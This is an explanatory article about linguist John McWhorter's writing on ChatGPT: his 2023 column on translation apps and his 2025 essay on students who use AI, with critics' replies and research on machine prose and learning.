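# John McWhorter's New York Times columns on ChatGPT and AI-generated prose

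## Who is John McWhorter, and what has he published about ChatGPT?

John McWhorter (born 1965) is an American linguist who teaches at Columbia University and writes an opinion column for The New York Times. His documented writing on ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, consists of a July 2023 Times column, mainly about translation, and an October 2025 essay in The Atlantic, mainly about students and reading. He has no documented Times column specifically about the prose that chatbots write.

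### Linguist and columnist

McWhorter earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1993 with a dissertation on Saramaccan, a creole spoken by about 58,000 people of West African descent in Suriname. A creole is a language that develops through contact between people who have no common language and that later generations speak as their own. He taught at Cornell and then at Berkeley, left in 2003 for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, and has taught at Columbia since 2008. He specializes in language change and language contact and also teaches Western civilization and music history, according to New York Live Arts' short biography, *John McWhorter*.

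McWhorter's best-known academic argument is that languages naturally accumulate irregularities and lose them only when large numbers of adults have to learn the language. Creoles are the extreme case, but he finds milder versions in the histories of English, Mandarin and Persian. Some linguists dispute this, including Mauro Giuffrè of the University of Palermo, who has objected that McWhorter's notions of simplicity and complexity are impressionistic and depend on comparisons with European languages. McWhorter is also a persistent critic of the idea that the language people speak determines how they see the world. In *The Language Hoax* (2014), he argues that language has only a minute influence on thought, a position relevant to what he later wrote about translation software.

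Many readers know him better for his writing on race, above all *Woke Racism* (2021). He wrote occasional opinion pieces for the Times for several years before becoming a regular columnist there in 2021, and he also writes a newsletter for the paper. His columns have covered topics such as affirmative action, reparations and hip-hop as American poetry. He has occasionally written about software. In a 2016 article for Time magazine, he argued that an algorithm cannot be racist because it has no intentions, and that engineers should treat unintended bias as a bug and fix it. He also hosts the language podcast Lexicon Valley and appears regularly on The Glenn Show, the economist Glenn Loury's podcast.

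### How ChatGPT produces text

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a large language model that its makers have set up to answer people in conversation. The model is a program that continues a passage one piece of a word at a time. Engineers first train it on a very large body of text. At each point in that text, the program assigns a probability to every word piece in its vocabulary, then adjusts its internal numbers to make the piece that actually comes next slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the probabilities reflect spelling, grammar and much of what people tend to write about any given subject.

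The model uses the same estimates to write an answer. Given the words "The cat sat on the," it might assign a high probability to "mat," a lower one to "sofa" and almost none to "of." The program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the passage and calculates again, until it reaches a marker that ends the answer. Developers also train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, which turns a program that continues text into one that responds to requests. A chatbot's writing style therefore depends partly on the training text and partly on what the developers and their raters preferred.

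Halpern (2023), in the New Yorker article *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet*, reported that ChatGPT had a million users within five days and a hundred million a month within two months. Google soon released its own chatbot, and Microsoft built OpenAI's model into its Bing search engine. Columnists on every subject now had a reason to write about the technology, especially those who were linguists.

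### Descriptivism and fingered speech

McWhorter brings two ideas to any new kind of writing. The first is descriptivism, the linguist's practice of recording how people use language instead of ruling on how they should. His work on Black English is a good example. Discussing his book *Talking Back, Talking Black* in *English in Black and White* (Lee, 2017), he said that most people take Black English for mistakes, when it is a dialect with its own complex rules and grammar. Linguists often illustrate the point with the verb "be." In Black English, "she be working" means that she works regularly, so using it for a single occasion breaks a rule of the dialect.

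He treats the rules of standard written English in the same spirit. In his Atlantic essay, which the blog post *If Only I Could Find Solace Here* (2025) reprints, he compares several of them to a dress code, including the Oxford comma, "fewer books" in place of "less books," and the distinction between "which" and "that," which he says the grammarian Henry Fowler invented. He still insists that people need to express themselves clearly. As a descriptivist, he can reject the authority of some rules without believing that all prose is equally good.

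Chatbots complicate the idea somewhat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) pointed out that a new word might appear in a chatbot's output before it reaches a dictionary, which a descriptivist might welcome. The same article recalled Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that was built to mimic what people wrote to it. Within a day, users had sent it so much abuse that it was posting praise of Hitler. Unlike a linguist, who can record a usage without repeating it, a program that learns from usage goes on to produce more of it.

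McWhorter calls texting and similar writing "fingered speech," treating it as casual speech typed with the fingers. The term shifts the comparison from essays, which make a text message look careless, to conversation, whose ordinary habits it shares. His Times column on translation includes an example of such talk: "Yeah, no — what about the pesto?" The sentence would look like a mistake in an essay, but it is clear between two people planning dinner, whether they say it or type it.

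Descriptivism and the idea of "fingered speech" do not fit machine prose well. Descriptivism concerns how people use language, and a chatbot's output may not count as usage until a person adopts it. Fingered speech has a speaker, which an essay composed by a chatbot lacks. McWhorter does not address either problem or use the term "fingered speech" in the Times column or the Atlantic essay.

### The Times column of July 2023

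In his Times column of July 25, 2023, McWhorter asks whether translation apps will make learning foreign languages obsolete. MultiLingual's *How AI is changing the way we study languages*, a response to the column, gives the day and the question. Barmé (2023) gives the year in *Read, read, read. Listen, listen, listen*, which lists the column under a slightly different headline. The column's full text is in circulation, so readers can check the argument themselves.

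McWhorter introduces ChatGPT with an anecdote. Shortly before Christmas 2022, within weeks of the chatbot's release, someone showed it to him by having it write an editorial in his style. That person then told it to translate the editorial into Russian, which it did instantly. McWhorter relays the opinion that the Russian was serviceable, then moves on to translation in general without analyzing the English imitation of his writing.

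The column begins with the decline of language teaching in the United States, where the share of middle schools offering a foreign language fell from 75 to 58 percent between 1997 and 2008. McWhorter writes that he has begun to doubt whether such figures are the tragedy they seem, and that technology is changing his mind. In Belgium he watched tourists from several countries use their phones to turn their own speech into English and French. He argues that most people who want a foreign language want it for practical purposes, such as booking a room or ordering a meal, and that software now handles those.

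McWhorter writes that translation apps cannot convey the nuances of casual talk, "for now, at least." His example is the sentence "Tomorrow I start my diet." Leaving out "will" or "am going to" adds a little drama, hinting that the speaker has put the diet off and is now bracing to start. A typical translation would keep the information but lose that hint.

In the column, McWhorter responds to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had argued in The Atlantic that his long struggles with foreign languages expressed his humanity and that the new technology would deprive people of that experience. McWhorter replies that he has spent his own life learning languages and never saw his partial successes as an expression of his spirit. When he first read a novel in a foreign language, he missed about two words in every paragraph, which to him meant only that he had more work to do. He also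 borrows the writer Graeme Wood's point that enjoying working out how other languages function is a personal quirk. This argument is persuasive about the majority who find language study a chore, but it is a weaker answer to Hofstadter's worry about the minority who don't, though McWhorter expects them to keep studying anyway.

The other objection is that a foreign language gives access to a different way of thinking. McWhorter considers that idea oversold, as he did in *The Language Hoax*, and doubts that the French or Spanish most Americans pick up at school gives them much of that access anyway. Readers who think language plays a larger role in thought will find the column's conclusion harder to accept.

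His evidence varies in strength. The school figures stop in 2008, long before ChatGPT, so the decline they show had other causes. The tourists in Belgium are an anecdote, and the 200 million downloads he cites for one translation app are evidence of demand but don't measure how well the app worked. His most telling figure is that fewer than one in 100 American students become proficient in a language they learned at school. If that is right, the apps are replacing a skill that very few students acquired. He predicts that language learning will become "an artisanal pursuit" for people moving abroad, people who want to read literature in the original, and enthusiasts such as himself.

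The column drew some notice among people who work with languages. MultiLingual called its question provocative, "perhaps overtly so," but noted that McWhorter himself does not expect language learning to disappear. Barmé, the editor of the website China Heritage, listed the column as further reading for a chapter that urges people to learn modern and literary Chinese "Before It's Too Late."

### The Atlantic essay of October 2025

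The later piece, "My Students Use AI. So What?", ran in The Atlantic, not the Times. In it, McWhorter argues that the decline of book reading and students' reliance on AI for their essays both deserve less alarm than educators usually express. The Atlantic had published it by October 24, 2025, when the blog post *If Only I Could Find Solace Here* reproduced the whole text without McWhorter's name or the original headline. The authorship is still secure, because the education writer Frederick Hess names the author, magazine and title in *Of AI and Our Desire to Believe the Kids are Alright*, and the passages he quotes match the reprint. Jacobs (2025) also credits the essay to McWhorter in The Atlantic, in a November 8 post titled *Kids prefer memes and make-up videos to 'War and Peace'*.

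McWhorter's essay "My Students Use AI. So What?" almost certainly also appeared under the headline "Why I'm Not Freaking Out About My Students Using AI," so it could be counted twice by mistake. A news aggregator lists the second headline as The Atlantic's, and its summary quotes a sentence about scrolling on a phone on a park bench that is also near the beginning of "My Students Use AI. So What?" The rest of the summary follows that essay's opening as well.

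Readers could also easily mistake the essay for a Times column, because Hess introduces McWhorter as a "New York Times columnist" just before criticizing what McWhorter wrote for the other publication. The distinction matters because the essay contains McWhorter's fullest documented account of AI and student writing, while the Times column does not discuss student essays.

### What is missing

The translation column is McWhorter's only documented Times column on ChatGPT from late 2022 to December 2026. No documented Times column of his covers the style of chatbot prose, the em dashes that many readers now take as a sign of it, how chatbots handle Black English, or students who hand in machine-written work. Such a column may still exist. He writes for the paper regularly, and other writers tend to quote only the pieces they want to argue with, so a mild or passing remark could easily have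 gone unmentioned elsewhere.

McWhorter has no documented interviews about ChatGPT, and no documented episodes of Lexicon Valley or The Glenn Show on the subject. As a linguist who talks about language for a living, he has very probably discussed it on the air.

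## What has he said about the quality of chatbot prose, and does it hold up?

McWhorter has two documented judgments of AI-generated text in The New York Times. In his July 2023 column, he relayed the opinion that a ChatGPT translation was serviceable. In an Opinion video from early 2026, he described an article that AI had made from his own podcast as one of the strangest he had ever read. Both judgments are believable, but each concerns a single text, so together they are weak evidence of how well chatbots write in general. A podcast he recorded in December 2022 provides some further evidence, because its host put the same questions to him and to ChatGPT.

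### McWhorter and ChatGPT answer the same question

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed McWhorter for The 80,000 Hours Podcast, had hoped to bring him together with a chatbot, but technical problems prevented this. Wiblin instead told ChatGPT to answer as a linguistics professor at Columbia and asked it some of his questions without McWhorter taking part.

One question was whether learning another language makes a person smarter. McWhorter said he wanted to answer yes, but that research had not supported the idea that bilingual people are better at planning and focusing. He admitted he had once said the opposite in a TED Talk. ChatGPT replied that studies have shown bilingual people often are better at those things, and added that the benefit can vary with the individual and the context. When Wiblin asked for a bolder and more controversial opinion, it repeated the sentence about the individual and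 the context word for word.

Wiblin called ChatGPT "incredibly well-spoken" but said it tended to avoid taking sides. McWhorter was also undecided when Wiblin asked whether schools should teach foreign languages, but his answer was more informative than ChatGPT's, whose qualification would have suited almost any question about education. He explained that many of his neighbors would rather speak Spanish than English, and he could see his daughters getting on more warmly with them in Spanish, but he doubted that the girls would make friends that way.

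McWhorter also explained in the interview when he thinks a hedge is worth keeping. He defended a teenager who had found strangers in a room he had reserved and said there were "like grandparents and like kids" inside. The boy used "like" to warn his listener that the group was bigger than one might expect. McWhorter was less patient with "sort of," which he often hears as an unnecessary hedge, although part of him finds it considerate. He did not apply this distinction to ChatGPT, but it fits the chatbot's phrase "it is important to note," which appeared in both of its answers and didn't help the listener.

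The comparison covers only a few questions, and everyone knew which answers came from the machine. Wiblin used a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, several generations behind the models of late 2026. Its evasiveness is good evidence of how the first ChatGPT wrote, but poor evidence of how later models write.

### The "serviceable" translation

McWhorter's only documented assessment of ChatGPT's output is a brief one in his July 2023 column. He called the English editorial "intriguing enough" and the Russian "hardly artful" but "quite serviceable." He quoted neither text and did not name the person who vouched for the Russian, so readers cannot check the assessment.

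He concluded only that software that can translate an editorial adequately can probably handle a hotel booking, which uses simpler language. That inference is reasonable for written requests but weaker for speech, because an app in a noisy hotel lobby first has to recognize what the guest said.

A blogger who signs as marco attacked the word "serviceable" in a hostile reply to the column. He thought it arrogant to settle for an adequate translation, because people who speak only one language leave everyone else to cope with the app's mistakes. He also predicted that the apps would be bad and that most users would not notice. He has a point, since someone who knows no Russian cannot tell whether a Russian message is wrong or accidentally rude, and the recipient has to sort out the confusion. But marco gave no example of a bad translation, and much of his post is a complaint about Americans.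 McWhorter was mainly defending the apps for tasks such as ordering a meal, where a mistake usually does little harm and is soon discovered. The objection would be stronger against using them for a contract or a medical consultation.

McWhorter's tolerance of plain translation is consistent with his views on Shakespeare. He told Wiblin that modern audiences cannot follow the plays in performance because too many familiar words have changed their meaning. "Generous," for example, meant "noble." He would like someone to adjust the plays, and he remarked that Julius Caesar in accessible modern French is "just a play." He cares more about whether an audience understands a text than about keeping its original wording, so "serviceable" is warmer praise from him than from a literary critic.

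His view of language teaching shifted between the podcast and the column. In December 2022 he said advances in translation technology had made the subject fraught, but his "real answer" was still yes, children should learn other languages. Seven months later he called the expected decline in language learning "a kind of progress." He had already raised most of the same considerations with Wiblin, so the change was in emphasis.

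The column's reservation about casual speech now holds up less well than the rest. McWhorter was writing about apps that typically received one sentence at a time, and a single sentence often doesn't reveal its speaker's tone. A user can give a chatbot the whole conversation and tell it what tone to keep. His example of a man announcing his diet was a fair criticism of the typical translation app in 2023, but it doesn't show a lasting limit on what software can translate.

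### The video about "slop"

McWhorter was much harsher in the Times Opinion video, according to the excerpt and summary in Briefly's *When the Internet Cooks, It Serves Slop*. The page has no date, but the video probably appeared between January 9, 2026, when the American Dialect Society chose "slop" as its 2025 word of the year, and late February. The summary mentions that choice, and McWhorter refers to Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine as "almost four years ago."

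The American Name Society's *“Slop” is the American Dialect Society’s 2025 Word of the Year* defines the term as low-quality content produced in large quantities, most typically by generative AI. More than three hundred people took part in the Dialect Society's deliberations and vote. The nominee a year earlier was "AI slop," but by 2025 people often understood "slop" alone to refer to AI. A video's summary connects the word's older meaning with things that slosh around, such as cow dung, and McWhorter finds the image repulsive and denigrating.

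After the invasion of Ukraine, McWhorter devoted an episode of his podcast, Lexicon Valley, to the Ukrainian language. He later noticed an article circulating that was the same episode, "eaten up and then regurgitated by A.I." He called this his introduction to slop "being applied to me." He argues that the flood of such material has reduced AI from a powerful mystery to an everyday nuisance, and sometimes a dangerous one.

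The example supports a complaint about careless reuse of other people's work. It is weaker evidence about chatbot prose, since McWhorter does not identify the program or say what instructions it received. The chatbot also may not have caused all the errors. An episode about Ukrainian would presumably include Ukrainian words, which automatic transcription software could easily garble before a chatbot wrote anything.

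His larger claim depends on quantity, because peculiar articles are a nuisance only in large numbers. AI text is common. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) cites a 2025 Brookings survey in which 32 percent of small businesses used AI for customer service and outreach, and 16 percent of individuals used large language models for communication or social media. Those figures don't measure how much of the text was bad.

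Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, dislikes machine prose because it is too smooth, which is nearly the opposite of the peculiarity in McWhorter's article. She told Axios that people who try to match ChatGPT's polish dull their own voices and end up with the "LinkedIn average," the bland corporate style of the professional networking site. Both criticisms can be right, because rewriting a muddled transcript is a different task from tidying an email.

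McWhorter's tone changed considerably between "intriguing enough" and "regurgitated," but he may not have changed his mind about what chatbots can do. In 2022 an acquaintance showed him an imitation as a demonstration, whereas the later article reused his actual work and circulated without his involvement. He could have enjoyed the first and resented the second without contradicting himself.

### Three other views in the Times

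Other writers have dealt with machine prose more directly in the Times. None of the three pieces below is a reply to McWhorter.

Tressie McMillan Cottom, a sociologist and Times columnist, wrote about ChatGPT in December 2022. She compared its output to Muzak, the background music that turns actual songs into "mere sounds." Her main argument is about voice, which she defines as a relationship between the reader, the world and the writer. In the passage in CITAP's *Tressie McMillan Cottom on ChatGPT*, she writes that ChatGPT can "only mimic a writer." By that definition, the editorial in McWhorter's style had no voice of its own, however well it copied his habits. Her argument is about where a text comes from, so even a perfect imitation would not refute it, but it also cannot show that readers would notice anything missing. She also made a more testable prediction, that such tools would catch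 on and then under-deliver, and they did catch on quickly.

In a March 2023 essay, the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the philosopher Jeffrey Watumull, who directs AI work at a technology company, argued that chatbots are "stuck in a prehuman or nonhuman phase of cognitive evolution." Boing Boing (2023) praised the essay for explaining how artificial intelligence differs from human intelligence and for warning against the hype around ChatGPT. A linguistic anthropologist replied in Fortune (2023) that people are both highly original and highly unoriginal with language, and that chatbots reveal patterns already present in human conversation. The two sides were partly addressing different questions. The anthropologist was asking what people usually do with language, while Chomsky and his co-authors were asking what kind of mind can have it, which the quality of chatbot prose would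 not settle.

Sam Kriss's December 2025 essay, "Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?," is the closest of the three to literary criticism. *Sam Kriss on AI Writing* (2025), a blog post with excerpts, describes a test he tried shortly after ChatGPT's release. He asked for an extremely funny episode of "The Simpsons" with lots of jokes, and ChatGPT wrote a script in which the family members tickled one another and laughed. Kriss attributes this to overfitting, in which a program follows patterns in its training data too closely. ChatGPT had apparently learned to associate jokes with laughter and laughter with tickling. Kriss says ChatGPT still cannot be funny, but the script comes from the earliest version and is weak evidence about later ones.

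Another blogger, in *What the New York Times Gets Right (and Wrong) About AI Writing*, said the essay had identified many of the frustrations of writing with AI, and then had ChatGPT critique the essay. ChatGPT began by summarizing Kriss's view of AI writing as "pervasive, recognizable, and increasingly irritating." Readers often associate lists of three like this one with chatbots.

### The words chatbots overuse

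Researchers have confirmed part of what Kriss describes. Science Friday reported on a study that began when readers of scientific papers noticed a sudden increase in words such as "delve" and "realm." The researchers compared recent abstracts with abstracts from a few years earlier, before chatbots were widely available, and concluded that AI-written abstracts were more likely to use words from a list of about 20. Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* gives "intricate," "underscore" and "commendable" as further examples.

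Chatbots may overuse unusual words because of the ratings that developers use in training. If raters slightly favor formal-sounding answers, the model learns to use formal words more often than the people who wrote its training text. Developers can change this tendency, so a list of words a chatbot overuses describes particular versions and may not fit the models of late 2026.

Words that ChatGPT uses often, including "delve" and "meticulous," are also becoming more common in speech, according to an analysis of more than 700,000 hours of videos and podcasts described in Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*. Some of the speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT wrote, so the increase doesn't prove that people have adopted the words in their own speech.

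In 2022, Wiblin raised a related possibility with McWhorter, that translation software might one day carry most conversation and develop concepts of its own. McWhorter first doubted that a separate machine language could become established, because the software would keep receiving new material from real languages. He then granted that such a platform might shape how people communicate, and said the idea deserved a science-fiction writer and a movie. If the analysis of videos and podcasts is right, a mild version of this influence appeared within a few years, without any translation software.

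He was more confident that English cannot degrade. "When language breaks, we fix it," he told Wiblin. The new vocabulary gives no reason to doubt him, since people still understand one another when they say "delve" more often. But many critics of machine prose worry about a loss of variety. Klebanov (2025), in *Linguists say ChatGPT is now influencing how humans write and speak*, describes research suggesting that AI is making people's style and vocabulary more alike. McWhorter's answer does not address this loss, which can happen even while a language works well.

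Word counts also cannot show whether a particular sentence is good. The linguist Colin Gorrie, in *Why ChatGPT writes like that*, points out that many of the devices people now treat as signs of AI come from classical rhetoric, and that writing teachers long recommended them. He thinks chatbots go wrong by using them with robotic consistency, because they lack the taste to know when one is appropriate. One suspicious phrase is therefore not enough to condemn a passage, since Gorrie is criticizing a habit that a reader can see only across many paragraphs.

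It is also unclear how reliably people recognize machine prose. The blogger who asked ChatGPT to critique Kriss believes that professors often do. Bender tries not to read any synthetic text, but she told Axios that people often send her some and "I won't know." Burnett (2026), in *Style Wars*, asks whether people need to tell the difference or whether they need a better appreciation of style. Personal impressions are a poor guide because readers remember the machine-written texts they caught and never learn about the ones they missed. McWhorter had an unusual advantage with the article about Ukrainian because he had recorded the original.

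## What does he say about students who write with AI, and how do critics answer?

In his October 2025 Atlantic essay "My Students Use AI. So What?" McWhorter says he is not troubled by students who have AI write their essays, as long as professors find other ways to teach them to develop an argument. His main critic, Frederick Hess, replies that students must learn to read and write unaided before they use AI. The two agree more than Hess's tone suggests, because both want students to write some essays without AI. The best recent experiment suggests that much depends on whether students use a chatbot to explain a subject or to write about it for them.

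### Books and screens

*If Only I Could Find Solace Here* reprints the full essay, which begins with the decline in reading. McWhorter says his tween daughters are not the bookworms he was, and he accepts that young people in general read less than they used to. In a 1976 survey, about 40 percent of American twelfth graders said they had read six or more books for pleasure in the past year, and 11.5 percent said they had read none. By 2022 the two figures had roughly reversed.

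He denies that this will make people stupid. He writes that print is now one medium among several, and that the growth of newsletters and podcasts shows that people want more ideas. He also rejects the claim that books are better because readers have to imagine the scenes. He argues that nobody complains that theater spares audiences the work of reading the play, and he doubts that anyone would prefer the television series "Severance" as a radio show. He thinks both his daughters are wittier than he was at their age, largely because of the comic and stylized language they find online. Still, he has begun limiting how much "digital junk" they watch.

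McWhorter's comparison with theater is a good answer to the argument about imagination, but a weaker answer to the worry about attention, since a play takes far more concentration to follow than a short clip. Newsletters and podcasts also take concentration, but he gives no figures for how many teenagers follow them. His claim that his daughters are witty is a father's impression of two children who live in a house full of books.

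McWhorter also doubts that earlier students read as much as people suppose. Few of his college classmates finished their assignments, and he remembers a long Kierkegaard reading that the professor never mentioned. After a student complained that he assigned too much, he switched to shorter passages that the class was sure to discuss.

### His replacement for the take-home essay

McWhorter says he will never again assign a five-paragraph essay on an abstract topic, such as irony in *Pride and Prejudice*, because AI can now write it. He compares assigning one now to assigning fractions as if students had no calculator on their phones. He adds that students will probably let AI do such work after college, so he doesn't blame them for doing it now. He also loathed these essays as a student. He never knew what made one good, and he thinks they kept him from discovering that he could love writing.

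He still wants students to learn to develop an argument, which he considers the whole point of the old assignment. Some essays therefore become blue-book exams, handwritten in class. Others ask for a personal view, drawing on class discussion, on questions such as how society might come to embrace art that at first seems ugly. He also wants professors to set more standards for class participation.

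The blue-book exam is the most dependable of these remedies. McWhorter believes AI can't answer the personal questions he assigns, but a student can give a chatbot the class notes and a few opinions, and a late-2026 model will turn them into a plausible personal essay.

McWhorter is more willing to let students go without learning grammar rules. He writes that avoiding dangling participles is now like growing your own food or tying a bow tie, a skill people once needed. He hopes students will spend the time they save thinking for themselves.

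### Hess's reply

Hess, an executive editor of Education Next, had replied by November 8, 2025, when Jacobs quoted him. He usually admires McWhorter but found this essay "glibly unserious." His main objection is that students should learn to write essays unaided before they use AI, just as they should master computation before they use a calculator, because writing unaided is how they learn to think critically and communicate clearly. He adds that adults don't hand a tween the car keys or an electric saw without training.

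Hess takes a related point from his colleague Robert Pondiscio, who calls AI "a knowledge amplifier, not a knowledge substitute." A person who knows a subject can recognize a bad answer, while a beginner is likely to believe it. Pondiscio also observes that AI can produce an essay without the effort that was supposed to change the student.

Hess then cites past enthusiasm for classroom technology. In 2006 the dean of Stanford's education school mocked the idea that students should still learn the periodic table when they could Google it. A 2012 article on the education site Edutopia assured teachers that students with engaging problems to solve wouldn't want to play games on their new devices. In 2013 a Brookings scholar urged schools to use students' phones to transform teaching. Schools are now trying to reverse the effects of those phones. This history is a good reason to distrust the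 enthusiast Hess cites who promises that AI will multiply learning by 2.6 to 5 times. It counts for less against McWhorter's claim that the take-home essay has stopped working. Hess does not explain how a teacher could make it work again.

Hess also suspects that McWhorter, like most parents, badly wants to believe his children are doing fine. That is a reasonable caution about the daughters' wit, but it has no bearing on the essay assignment. Hess is wrong to say that McWhorter considers firm limits on devices misguided, since Hess himself mentions that McWhorter limits his daughters' viewing.

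Hess concedes that blue-book exams, challenging prompts and class participation can help, but he calls them "a half-hearted rearguard action" because McWhorter has already accepted AI for much of the work. The exams do address much of Hess's objection, since students have to know how to argue to write them without a computer. But they may not provide practice. A student who lets a chatbot write everything before the exam will be unprepared for it, and a timed essay leaves little room for revision. McWhorter doesn't say how often his students write in class. His exams also require more grammar than his bow-tie comparison implies, because students can't use AI to fix their sentences.

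### "They will use it at work"

McWhorter's argument about working life is the weakest part of his essay. Jenny Maxwell, an executive at the company that makes Grammarly, believes that teachers who withhold AI writing tools are telling students their coursework is irrelevant to the job market. Yet even she acknowledged, in a Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *What do students lose when they stop writing?* (2026), that students must write well enough to know which of the software's suggestions to reject. Schools have reason to teach students to use AI well if they will use it at work, but that doesn't justify skipping the writing practice that lets them judge the results.

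Hess's calculator example is also open to question. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, which pooled 79 and 54 classroom studies and both found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. This partly supports McWhorter, but a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can supply an essay's thesis, evidence and wording.

### Experiments on writing with AI

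*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the most informative recent test, a randomized experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers let about half of them use AI, then tested everyone without it. In an unannounced second round about a week later, the students took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

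Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, where the others averaged 56.3 percent. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, and graders rated their unaided essays about a third of a point higher on a ten-point scale. Both later differences fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students who broke the rules during the first test may account for part of that gain, perhaps a fifth.

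The averages combine students who used ChatGPT in very different ways. About 61 percent of its users worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain concepts, while 9 percent had it do the work for them and most of the rest did both. The first essays of students who had it do the work scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of the group without AI, a very large gap. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread around their average. A week later, on their own, these students wrote slightly worse essays than the group without AI. The students who used ChatGPT as a tutor kept most of their lead on the test.

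This pattern fits both Hess's warning about shortcuts and McWhorter's belief that AI need not stop students from thinking. But the 9 percent is only about half a dozen people, and they chose for themselves how to use the tool. They may have been less interested in the topic from the start.

The experiment also held study time nearly constant, whereas students at home can let AI do the work and stop studying. For this reason, Contractor and Reyes say their results do not imply that widespread AI use will raise learning overall. They measured knowledge of a topic over one week, not the writing ability that students build over years. Their volunteers had an average SAT score of 1386 and attended a college where more than 80 percent of students already used AI, so the results are weak evidence about the novices Hess worries about most.

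*Learning not cheating*, an earlier experiment by Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), tested writing skill more directly. People practiced writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. Forecasters expected the tool to impair learning, but the people who practiced with it improved more on a writing test the next day. The researchers suggest that AI can teach by supplying good examples at the right moment. But cover letters follow a fairly fixed pattern, so examples may be less helpful for learning to build an argument.

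A less encouraging study, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a large language model, with a search engine or unaided. Connectivity between brain regions was lowest in those using the model, and in the first session 83 percent of them could not accurately quote the essay they had just written. Brain activity is a poor substitute for a test of learning, and people naturally forget sentences they didn't compose. According to The Hechinger Report, the same study found that people who first wrote on their own showed more brain activity when they later used ChatGPT to improve their essays. The article suggests it may be best to use AI only after some initial thinking and drafting, though researchers still need to test this. Meyer, a researcher interviewed for the article, worries about giving AI tools to very weak writers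 and young children.

In *Artificial Education*, Lepore (2026) cites a high-school mathematics study that supports Hess more clearly. Students with ChatGPT did better while they had it, but once the researchers took it away, they did worse than students who had never used it. The design of the tool seems to matter, though. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners toward using AI as a tutor or working alongside it, and later test scores rose in four of them.

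### The return to in-class writing

Many teachers have already adopted McWhorter's main remedy. In May 2026 the Times reporter Dana Goldstein described responses from nearly 400 high-school and college educators to a callout about AI and writing instruction. Almost all were deeply rethinking how they teach writing, according to the excerpt on Diane Ravitch's blog (2026), and many had stopped assigning essays to write at home. Academica's *How the education sector has rethought writing instruction* notes that some told Goldstein they now give lessons on using AI ethically and critically.

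The educators chose to respond, so their answers cannot show how common the change is. Goldstein's figures from the research organization RAND are better evidence of what students do. The share of students who regularly used AI for homework rose from 48 to 62 percent between May and December 2025, and a third used it to draft or revise writing. Two-thirds said it harmed critical thinking.

Writing in class can also give students practice that an occasional exam does not. Bond, an English teacher at a Fort Worth high school that serves mostly low-income students, starts every class with several minutes of journaling and requires nearly all assignments to be handwritten, according to Michigan Public's *To keep AI out of her classroom* (2026). Carlo Rotella, who teaches English at Boston College, combines pen-and-paper and oral tests with more teaching of the writing process. He also collects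 the notes students make in the margins of their reading, according to Jacobs.

Colleges disagree about whether students should use AI at all in the rest of their work. The University of Sydney requires professors to give some assessments under secure conditions and to allow AI in others. Harvard College's dean has recommended encouraging AI even in writing-intensive classes, a policy that Lepore, who teaches there, calls outrageous. The philosophy department at Trinity College in Connecticut voted unanimously in November 2026 to forbid AI for any purpose, including brainstorming and compiling a bibliography, as Weinberg (2026) reported in *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use*.

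### Cruz, Taibbi and the value of writing

Joe Cruz, who chairs the philosophy department at Williams College, went further than McWhorter in a Times essay of September 29, 2026. He counts supervised essay exams, McWhorter's chief remedy, among the countermeasures in an "arms race" against AI, and he doubts that writing is the best way to learn to think. In passages that Coyne (2026) quotes in *Tuesday*, Cruz says there is only thin evidence that it is, and he traces the belief to a 1970s movement to teach writing in every subject. He cites Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates complains that written words cannot answer questions.

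Cruz let his students use AI on their final essays, within limits, and then gave each a 45-minute oral exam. He never suspected that AI had written a paper in any objectionable way, because the students discussed the ideas so readily. At least half of them were clearer in person than on paper. Coyne, a biologist, thinks Cruz was too credulous and asks whether he ran the essays through AI-detection software. The oral exam is good evidence that students understood their papers, but not that they wrote them, since a student can study an AI-written essay until she can defend it.

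The journalist Matt Taibbi (2026) was angrier. In *Writing is Good (He Said Controversially)*, he argues that people learn to write by risking painful rejection from human readers. Cruz's rules forbid students from asking AI for a thesis but let them ask it for objections, and Taibbi thinks its gentle criticism cannot replace a human reader's. He compares students taught this way to healthy people trained to shop on mobility scooters. His point about human readers is sound, but Cruz's students still had to face their professor for 45 minutes. Taibbi also misreads Cruz as saying that AI gives people "a clearer sense of what we believe." In the passage that Battelle (2026) quotes in *In Defense of Writing (and Reading, and Conversation)*, Cruz credits speaking and debate for that.

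Battelle, who teaches a course on AI and journalism, agrees with Cruz about allowing AI, with some caveats, but thinks writing and conversation are inseparable. He points out that Cruz chose to make his case in an essay. After reading about whether writing improves critical thinking, he concluded that researchers haven't settled the question. The evidence that writing helps people remember what they read is firmer, and Cruz accepts this. The American Spectator replied that "to write is to think twice," in a passage Welborn (2026) excerpted in *Writing Is Critical Thinking, Even in the Age of AI*. Cruz's students, by contrast, had to answer on the spot, which tests a different skill.

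Oral exams also take a lot of time. The linguist Naomi Baron writes, in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that American colleges relied on them before the 1870s and gave them up partly because classes grew too large. Cruz admits that his method would not suit every institution. Coyne asks how it would work in a course with 600 students, where 45-minute exams would take 450 hours.
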